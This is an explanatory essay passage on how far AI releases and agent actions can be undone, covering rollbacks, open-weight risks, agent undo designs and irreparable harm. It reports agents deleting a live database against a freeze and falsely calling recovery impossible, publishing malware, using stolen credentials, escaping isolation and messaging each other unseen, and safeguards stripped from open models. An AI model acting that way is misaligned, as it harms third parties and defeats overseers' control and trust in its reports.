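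Withdrawing a model can also disrupt products built on it. A customer's program usually names a particular model in each request. If the provider stops serving that model, the program receives an error. If the provider redirects the request to a newer model, the program keeps working, but the answers may change in ways that nobody has checked. Suppose an insurer's program relies on each claim summary beginning with a date, and the new model puts the date at the end. The program might file thousands of claims wrongly before anyone notices. OpenAI automatically redirected its users' old GPT-4o conversations and customised chatbots to newer models, which is convenient for most people but carries this risk.

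A rollback can cause similar trouble. Customers who adapted to the new version have to adapt back, and the old version may not suit conditions that have changed since the provider replaced it. Qin, Luan and colleagues point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) that an earlier version of a robot's skill performed well in the surroundings where it learned, which may since have changed.

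### Checking first or rolling back afterwards

The same paper compares two methods of dealing with bad updates. One is to test a new version before it goes into use, and the other is to use it at once but restore the old version if performance falls. Qin and colleagues tried both on a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg into a hole. The robot's skills went through 13 rounds of further training, each of which produced a candidate version. In the fifth, eighth and eleventh rounds, the researchers replaced the candidate with a deliberately damaged one. They ran the process four times with different random starting points, which gave 12 damaged versions for each method.

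Under the first policy, called a gate, the old and new versions each performed 30 fresh trials, and the new one went into use only if its average score was no more than 10% below the old one's. Under the second, every new version went into use immediately, and the system restored the previous version if the score fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. A third arm used every new version and never restored a previous one.

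| Policy | Damaged versions that went into use | Average fall in score when a damaged version was due | Undamaged versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0 of 12 | None | 22.5% |
| Use at once, roll back after a fall | 12 of 12 (9 then rolled back) | 17.6% | None |
| Use at once, never roll back | 12 of 12 | 14.5% | None |

The gate caught every bad version, but the researchers had nearly guaranteed this by setting the damage so that each one would score well below the 10% limit. The rejection rate for undamaged candidates is more informative. It was more than a fifth overall, though it ranged from zero in two of the runs to 50% in another. Nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were improvements, because ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

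Rollback was never triggered without cause, but it missed three damaged versions, all in the same run. Their scores had fallen by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, less than the 15% drop needed to trigger it. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but caused more false alarms. Rollback also did not measurably speed up recovery. Performance recovered in about one round with or without it, because the robot kept training, although in one case without rollback it did not recover in the time available.

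Qin and colleagues conclude that a developer should rely first on a gate and keep rollback as a backup. That seems right, particularly where a bad version can do lasting harm before anyone notices the problem. Their companion paper, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), supports adding stages between the two. In another simulated robot system, they ran each new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything, which revealed 40% of the faults that isolated testing had missed. When a version went wrong after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

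These were small simulations, and the gate measured the same score that the damage lowered, an advantage that real developers lack. OpenAI also had a gate in April 2025, but the sycophantic update passed it because OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy. The rollback then worked because people noticed the sycophancy after release.

### Weights outside the developer's control

None of these mechanisms is available once other people hold the weights. Deleting an open-weight model from a download site doesn't remove existing copies, or the altered versions that people have published as new models. Hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. To remove them all, somebody would have to find each one and persuade its host to take it down.

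Changing the licence achieves even less. A new licence normally governs only later copies or versions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence to everyone who follows its terms. Even where a developer can revoke a licence, it has to identify the people who are still using the model and take them to court. A large company would probably comply, but revocation is unlikely to stop somebody planning a fraud, who is already willing to break more serious laws.

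Safety patches issued after an open-weight model's release can reduce accidents but do much less about deliberate misuse, because users decide whether to install them. If a model gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, a clinic that uses it has good reason to install a corrected version, but someone who uses the model because it will help with a crime would rather keep the old one. Software companies rarely face this problem to the same degree, because a flaw in a program usually endangers the person running it.

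Safeguards built into the published model don't solve this problem either, because people can remove them. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times stripped them from a Meta model in under ten minutes. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

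The developer keeps some influence through the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. If the largest of these companies agreed to drop a model, most people without powerful computers would lose easy access to it. This partial withdrawal would work best against casual users.

Stolen weights raise similar difficulties. A developer that publishes a model chooses when to release it and can first test the version others will receive, whereas a theft may happen at any time and the developer may not learn of it for months. However, a thief may want to keep the model private, so there may be only a few copies. Police who acted quickly might in principle seize them all, though nobody could be sure they had.

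A theft can also release more capability than the developer offered to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and some of Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers that run beside it on the provider's servers. Someone who stole only the model's weights could run the model without those classifiers. The stolen copy would keep working even if Anthropic shut down its own service.

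### What a developer can do before release

A developer can do little after losing control of a model's weights, so most of the useful work comes earlier. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in the model, where it could still be uncovered.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards had been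 much less resistant, but these models were small by current standards and could still use dangerous information supplied in the question. An attacker with enough data and computing power can presumably also keep training for longer.

OpenAI used filtering for gpt-oss, but Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in The Irish Times that it could make a model "naive", unable to tell when somebody is using it for a malicious purpose. Filtering probably suits biology better than computer security. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with the skills for writing it.

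Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that models trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that modest changes to the attack could often defeat this defence and a similar one. The designers had tested against the attacks they anticipated. If the model were hosted, they could update the defence in response to new attacks, but a published model has to withstand every later attack without updates.

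Worst-case testing estimates how dangerous a model could become if its safeguards failed completely. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety tests, and it described the main one in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for "High" risk in those fields. It may have added slightly to the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance on the best of them. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

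This test suits an irreversible decision because it doesn't assume that the safeguards will survive. But it only measures what one team could do with the methods available that summer. Later users can combine the same weights with better training methods, better tools or other models. If OpenAI repeated the test a year later and got a worse result, it could not withdraw the model.

Staged access delays the irreversible step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, only to selected companies, so that they could strengthen their defences before models with similar skills became common. A developer of open-weight models could similarly host a model for several months before publishing the weights. But people using the hosted version have its safeguards on, so their behaviour shows little about what people will do with the weights without those safeguards,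 and the developer still needs the worst-case test.

These measures all apply to models that the developer intends to publish. Keeping a model's weights private depends on security. The developer can limit how many people and machines have access to the weights, encrypt stored copies and log every attempt to read them. It can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that store them. At ten megabits a second, the one-terabyte file from the earlier example would take a little over nine days to copy instead of about two hours, which gives security staff time to notice. Such a cap is practical because the answers a provider sends to users are tiny compared with the weights, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk.

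### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the copy in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By 3 August there were more than 270. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that would benefit from plentiful open models, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but not to assume they are wrong.

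The signatories concede that after release the weights are beyond the developer's control, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that open weights are worth this risk because they lower costs, encourage competition and let customers adapt models to their own needs. They also think closed models carry risks of their own. If an economy relies on a few providers, a breach or fault at one affects many people, and outsiders may be unable to see what went wrong.

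The three withdrawals give this argument some force. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, customers abroad lost a product overnight because of a decision they had no say in. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, people who preferred it could only complain. If these users had held the weights, they could have kept using the models for as long as they had machines to run them on. That would be valuable to a hospital that can't let its systems stop, and to a government that doesn't want another country to be able to stop its systems. But users have this independence only because the developer can't recall published weights, so the developer can't recall them from people who misuse them either.

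The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hosted models can block defenders' legitimate requests, because a classifier often can't tell whether someone who asks about a software flaw wants to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A security team responding to an attack may not have time to apply for special access. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also doesn't have to send confidential evidence to an outside company.

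This argument is strongest where defenders can act on what they learn. A software company that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw can fix it for most customers within days. A small clinic with one part-time technician may take a year to install the fix, and an attacker with the same model can use the flaw in the meantime. Whether an open release helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on the kind of attack, and the letter includes no measurements that would settle the question.

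Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether open-weight models should exist than about which ones are too dangerous to publish and who should have to prove it. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for a hosted model, because the provider can act after the first demonstrated harm, but harm from published weights is demonstrated only after it is too late to withhold the model.

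The best reply to this objection is that a release may change very little. People on both sides discuss marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If ten similar models are already available for download, an eleventh gives a criminal almost nothing new, and keeping it closed would deny its benefits to everyone else. Anthropic used the same reasoning about a hosted model when it argued that other models could already do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

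Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, but it can mislead when many developers use it in turn. Suppose each new release adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its starting level, although no single decision looked large. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest rival.

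When a developer justifies publishing a model's weights by comparing it with other models, the more relevant comparison is with models that people can already download. Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 included GPT-5.5, a closed model, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, also closed, as well as with open-weight models. A closed model of equal skill shows that the capability already exists, but its provider can still restrict it or switch it off. Comparing only with that model overlooks the fact that publishing weights adds a copy nobody can withdraw.

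## Undoing what AI agents have done

Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. A chatbot affects the world mostly through the people who read its answers, but an AI agent changes files, accounts and inboxes directly, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. How much can be undone depends on the kind of action.

An action is restorable if there is a saved copy of everything it changes. It is compensable if its effects reach further but a later action can offset them, and irreversible if no later action can reasonably do so. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies AI agents' actions similarly, but adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as looking up an order. The scheme goes back to database research from 1987.

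### One task with three kinds of action

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer called Anna Berg writes that the shop has charged her twice for a lamp. The agent opens the file of a different customer, Anna Bergman. It marks Bergman's order as refunded, pays £60 to Bergman's card and emails Berg a statement that contains Bergman's address and purchase history. An employee notices an hour later.

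The order file is easy to restore. The shop saved a copy before the agent started, and nobody else has changed the file since, so the employee replaces it with the copy.

The shop can only compensate for the mistaken refund. It can ask the payment company to cancel the payment, or charge Bergman £60 and explain why. Her balance then returns to where it was, but her bank statement shows two puzzling entries, and she may already have spent the money.

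Nobody can take back the statement. The shop can apologise to Bergman and ask Berg to delete the email, which she probably will, but she has seen the address. If the email had gone to a former partner Bergman was hiding from, Bergman might have to move house.

Mail programs offer commands called "undo send" or "recall", which make it seem that a sent email can be taken back. Some programs hold each message for a few seconds before sending it, so a user who cancels in time has never sent anything. Others deliver the message and, if the user recalls it, send the recipient's mail system a request to delete it. That system may not delete the message, especially if it belongs to another organisation. Even if it does, the recipient may already have read the email, seen its first lines in a notification or forwarded it.

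The same command can fall into different classes in different settings. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists deleting an account's archives as irreversible, but if the company has another copy, the deletion is restorable. The paper treats a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a correction. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's address. Developers therefore can't classify actions from a list of commands alone. *POLAR* (2026) replaces the sharp classes with a graded score for each action, so that its side effects and the difficulty of reversing it are visible before the agent acts.

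### Checkpoints and compensating actions

Software that can undo an agent's work must save a checkpoint before the agent acts. The checkpoint is a copy of the files, the database and the agent's working notes. While the agent works, the software logs every effect outside the checkpoint, along with the details needed to reverse it. The developer has already paired each kind of action with a compensating action that reverses its effects. If the task goes wrong, the software runs the compensating actions, starting with the one for the agent's most recent action, and then restores the checkpoint.

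Database researchers call this design a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long transactions. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into small ones, each with a single compensating operation. If an agent completes actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ and then fails, the software runs the compensating operations c₃, c₂ and c₁, in that order.

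The order matters because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop's agent sets up a new customer.

| Step | What the agent does | What the log must keep | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens an account | Account number | Close the account |
| 2 | Adds £20 of credit | Account number, credit reference | Remove the credit |
| 3 | Spends the credit on a lamp | Order number | Cancel the order and return the credit |

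If the software closed the account first, it might no longer be able to cancel the order or remove the credit.

Researchers have built several versions of this for AI agents, two of which *POLAR* describes. SagaLLM generates its compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate "undo agent" works back through. A language model used for recovery may make up a detail it needs. *RAC* raises this objection to SagaLLM, which relies on a model to find the inputs for each compensating action. In the shop, an invented order number could cancel a stranger's order. Ordinary code that copies the number from the log would avoid the problem, but somebody has to write it for every tool the agent uses.

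Restoring a checkpoint can also cause a new error. Say the software saves a checkpoint at 9:00, the agent pays a refund at 9:05, and something crashes at 9:06. The software restores the 9:00 checkpoint, in which the agent's notes contain no refund, so the agent pays it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this type of failure, in which a rollback removes the record of an outside effect but not the effect. The shop can guard against it by keeping the log separate from the checkpoint and giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment company ignores a repeat. Such methods work for services designed to support them, but *Safe to Resume?* found no general mechanism that ties an agent's checkpoints to its outside effects.

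### Where undoing breaks down

The simplest failure is a missing backup. A company may never have made one, or may have stored it where the agent had permission to delete it. Saving an agent's state frequently also costs money, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of each save grows with the amount of text the agent is working from. A developer who saves less often to reduce that cost loses more work with each rollback.

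Changes that other people have made since the checkpoint are harder to deal with because restoring it can erase them, as happened with the two new pages in the shared document. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require changes to what the others did. If a pricing agent mistakenly lists a £60 lamp at £6, a sales agent may sell forty of them before anyone notices, and a third agent may order more stock. The shop can correct the price in a second, but it still has forty customers expecting a lamp and a supplier expecting payment.

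Those customers and that supplier are outside parties, so the shop can't run a compensating action on them without their cooperation. The supplier may accept a cancellation, or it may already have shipped the goods.

Late detection makes all these problems worse. If the shop keeps daily backups for 30 days and finds a corrupted file 45 days after the damage, every copy it has left is corrupted too. By then, money that a bank could have stopped on the first day has moved on, and more people have acted on the wrong information.

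An agent's memory can also be hard to clean. *Revisable by Design* treats what an agent has learned during a task as always reversible, because the software can cut the recent text out of the agent's working context. That holds within one session, but many agents now keep memories between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that deleting a stored fact often leaves summaries based on it intact. The shop's agent might have saved a note that Anna Berg lives at Anna Bergman's address. Restoring the order file would not remove that note, and the agent could send Berg's next lamp to the wrong house.

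Some agents also revise their own prompts and tools. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a limited trial before an agent permanently adopts such a revision, because rolling it back later would not undo the agent's external actions.

Researchers have worked much more on giving agents memories than on reversing what agents do with them. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27, about 6%, offer any form of rollback. Even fewer can reverse a completed outside effect such as a payment, since the 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own stored facts and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses or what resources it requires.

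The survey covers research rather than commercial products and doesn't claim to be complete. Many of the 435 works also had no particular reason to include rollback. But the tests used to compare agents give researchers little incentive to add it. Ding and colleagues note that these tests count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if no one could trace and reverse it later.

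### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to read a file or send a message. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

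These classifications are uncertain because Claude, Anthropic's own model, made them, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The researchers checked the method against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Claude probably also misses some involvement, since an employee may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

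Claude also judged each call separately. A call that copies a customer's record and another that posts a file to a website may each look harmless, but together they publish the record. Whether deleting a file is irreversible depends on whether the customer has a backup, which the call alone doesn't show.

Even a share of 0.8% adds up over millions of tool calls, and the share is presumably higher among calls that change something, since many only read. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where work is unusually easy to restore because programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their code. The share would be very different for an agent that handles a clinic's correspondence. However, some of the riskiest calls seem to have come from security tests, so part of the apparent danger was simulated.

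The averages don't show whether anyone checked the 8,000 calls that mattered most. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The data cover one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, before the more capable models of mid-2026. Anthropic expects agents to move into riskier work and act more independently.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

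When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, Replit told him a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He then found that the rollback worked. SFist (2025) reported that Replit later confirmed a backup had restored the database and blamed the agent's false statement on "hallucination".

The agent deleted a company's live database, but the data could be restored because a copy existed. The agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and a more trusting customer might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

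According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses later edits and database changes across the whole development environment and removes the later conversation with the agent. A customer who uses it may lose legitimate work, along with the conversation that would help explain what went wrong. After the incident, Replit began separating test databases from live ones so that an agent's mistake during development would not reach real data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

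### A package on fifteen systems

A year later, an Anthropic model took an action that nobody could fully reverse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python code.

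PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained that company's login credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

Removing the package stopped new downloads but did nothing for the 15 systems that had already run it. The security company could cancel the stolen credentials. This is a good compensating action because it makes them useless from then on, but it can't reverse whatever access the model had while they still worked.

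A company also can't cancel stolen credentials if it doesn't know they were taken. Anthropic found this incident and two others in a review that began on 23 July 2026, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Early in the test, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Replit's agent had made nearly the opposite mistake, describing a restorable deletion as permanent. These are only two cases, but they are a reason not to let an agent alone judge whether its next action is reversible. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a newer model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it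 had already broken into a company's application.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents caused more damage the same month when they escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

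Hugging Face could undo much of the damage. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. It also found no evidence of tampering with the public models and verified that its published software was clean. Tampering with either would have been far harder to undo, because people all over the world download those files.

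The agents had gained access to some internal datasets, and the secrecy of that data could not be restored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can delete the public copy, but not any copies that other people have downloaded. Test data also loses some of its value once it is public, because later models may learn the answers in training.

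Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done before it could undo it. It used AI to reconstruct their actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work, a real case of the problem that the open-weights letter described. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the breach the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

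An OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents left messages for one another in a shared internal system and reached the internet without permission. The people who rebuilt that system after an outage in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was, and the rebuild happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI finished the rebuild on 8 July, and the agents started a new message board the same day. The rebuild had removed the messages but not the behaviour that produced them, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI later isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs.

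### Approval before an irreversible step

An obvious safeguard for actions that can't be undone is to have a person approve them first. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* recommends that developers classify an agent's actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for those whose effects can't be compensated for. The shop could let its agent edit order files and pay small refunds without asking, but require an employee's approval before it sends personal data.

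Requiring approval only for irreversible actions saves reviewers a great deal of time. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 0.8% are irreversible, and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking every call would take more than five and a half hours, while checking only the eight irreversible ones would take under three minutes. The work may be delayed for longer than that, because an agent that needs approval at midnight, and the customer it is serving, may have to wait until morning.

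Frequent requests also lead to habitual approval. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless edits is unlikely to read the next request carefully. Anthropic's study provides some evidence from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

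Anthropic doesn't regard this as carelessness, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong. On this basis, the company argues against rules requiring a human to approve every action. It sells agents, and approvals make them slower, but the argument is reasonable for programming, where a user who spots a bad edit can usually restore the old version. It is much weaker for irreversible actions. By the time someone watching the shop's agent sees that it has emailed the wrong Anna, interrupting it can't recall the email.

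Approval works only if the person can see the mistake. If the shop's software showed only "Send statement to customer?", an employee would probably click yes. If it showed that the statement belonged to Anna Bergman and the email address to Anna Berg, the employee would have a fair chance of noticing. *Task-State Governance* proposes a similar preview for rollbacks, which marks the effects the software can't undo. The same information would be more useful before the agent acts.

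The software also has to enforce the rule. Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to proceed without human approval, but it did. A model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, but an agent without permission to delete the database can't delete it until somebody grants that permission.

A developer can sometimes avoid the need for approval by making the action less final. The shop could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days. It could email a link to the statement instead of the statement, and disable the link if someone spots the error before the recipient opens it. But a ten-minute delay is a nuisance when a customer is waiting for a security code, and a customer who has asked the shop to erase her data may not want it to stay in a folder for a month.

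Approvals and delays apply only to routes the developer knows about. Mythos 5 published its package through an internet connection that Anthropic believed did not exist, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of an environment meant to isolate them. In either case, an approval prompt on the agents' ordinary tools might not have appeared. Those tests needed a network that was actually closed and someone watching closely enough to notice any opening.

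## Harms that cannot be repaired

Any act is irreversible if people describe it narrowly enough. A shop that charges a customer twice can return her money within the hour, but it can't return the time she went without it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, makes the same point about somebody who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working. The word "irreversible" is therefore useful only once people have specified what needs to be restored, which in the shop's case is the money.

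Sunstein distinguishes several concerns that people express with the word "irreversible". Some mean that a loss is grave and that restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult. Permanence makes such a loss worse, but a minor loss, such as that of a wisdom tooth, does not call for special precautions just because it is permanent.

Economists call a decision irreversible when it closes off later choices, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. A developer makes such a decision when it publishes a model's weights. It gives up some option value, the value of being able to choose later, before it knows how large that value is.

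Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if the available remedies are not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedies are enough. He also takes from environmental ethics the idea that some things have no equivalent. People will spend only a limited amount to save a species of tiger, but they don't think a cheque for that amount replaces the tigers.

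An AI deployment can be irreversible without causing serious harm, and a reversible one can cause harm that is permanent. If a student publishes the weights of a small model that writes limericks, the release cannot be undone, but it harms nobody. In the earlier example of the clinic, the provider could still withdraw the model but could not restore the patients' privacy. A company that checked only whether it could withdraw its models would therefore worry about harmless releases like the student's and overlook lasting harms like the patients' loss of privacy.

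### A working test

Four questions help sort harms by how repairable they are: what someone has lost, whether a substitute exists, what restoration would cost, and how long it would take.

| What somebody has lost | Substitute | Cost of restoration | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database with a good backup | The backup | A few hours of an engineer's work | Hours |
| A secret password | A new password | Almost nothing | Minutes |
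| A wisdom tooth | None, and few people want one | Not worth paying | Not worth waiting |
| A hospital's ability to work without AI | Temporary staff, in part | Months of retraining and lower output | Months or years |
| The privacy of a medical record | None | No payment achieves it | Never |
| A life | None | No payment achieves it | Never |

Most harms are harder to repair than a compromised password but less final than a death. As Sunstein says of damaged land, the question is usually how much restoration costs, since people can regrow even a forest if they are willing to pay and wait.

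The time needed to repair a harm also has to be compared with the time available. A hospital may accept taking a year to rebuild its staff's skills, but a patient who needs an operation this week cannot wait that long.

### Death, injury and infection

Death is irreversible for much the same reason as deleting a database that has no backup. The brain begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, and no copy of what it held exists. Some injuries are also permanent. A broken arm usually mends, but nerve fibres in the spinal cord hardly regrow, so a person with a severed cord stays paralysed however much money a court awards.

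AI systems have already contributed to deaths. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber quickly stopped its self-driving tests in every city where it ran them, but this could not undo her death. Bereaved families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides, though a chatbot's contribution to a suicide is much harder to establish than a car's role in a collision.

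A pathogen is harder still to deal with, because it reproduces. A factory that sells a poisonous batch of tinned fish knows how many tins it has to find, and that number can only fall. A virus has no fixed number of copies. If each infected person infects R others, then

new cases in round n = Rⁿ

If each case infects two others (R = 2) and each round of infection takes five days, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round, 100 days later. To end the outbreak, health workers have to push R below 1 through vaccines, isolation or treatment, and hold it there until the last chain of infection dies out. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Eradication could not reverse the deaths smallpox had already caused, and it took 184 years from the first vaccine in 1796 to the official declaration in 1980.

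AI-assisted epidemics have so far only been forecast. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that there has been no major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack so far. He adds that the danger is more uncertain than that of hacking because there is less open research on it. He mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making harmful substances such as ricin. Ricin is a poison that can't spread from person to person, so the case is partial evidence about poisoning but has little bearing on epidemics.

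### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

When a thief copies a file, returning the copy does not undo the harm the way returning a stolen bicycle mostly does, because the thief may have made another copy. Even a thief who deleted every copy could not prove it, so outsiders can never know whether the remedy was enough.

Victims of data theft can at best make the stolen information useless. This works well for passwords, less well for a home address and not at all for a medical history. AI agents have already caused such losses, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal datasets.

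Dangerous knowledge spreads in the same way, but it harms third parties, and how long the harm lasts depends on what defenders can do. A method of exploiting a software flaw loses most of its value once people install the fix. A method of making a virus more infectious stays dangerous until enough people have taken a good vaccine. Even then, somebody might alter the virus to escape the vaccine.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model that contains dangerous knowledge can get that knowledge from it, unless the model's safeguards prevent this. Casper estimates that removing a model's safeguards by further training costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. People often upload the altered models for others to use, and he says that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 of them. Unguarded models have therefore already spread, but the claim that one will help cause a catastrophe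 is a prediction, and many of them are probably too weak to teach anyone anything very dangerous.

### Predicting the first major attack

Casper and several colleagues examine that prediction in detail in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 study from the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the mistakes that allowed it. Here they look for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. The study ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two fictional scenarios.

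Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a terrorist attack counts as "major" here if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds a billion dollars. These thresholds come from laws on advanced AI. They group irreparable harms with harms that may be repairable. Deaths are irreversible, but if attackers wiped a bank's computers, the bank might restore every account from backups within a week, at great expense.

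The authors expect the first such attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Casper thinks a company hosting a closed model can make it very secure, though not perfectly, by using every safeguard available to a host. Few of those safeguards work for open-weight models. Open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

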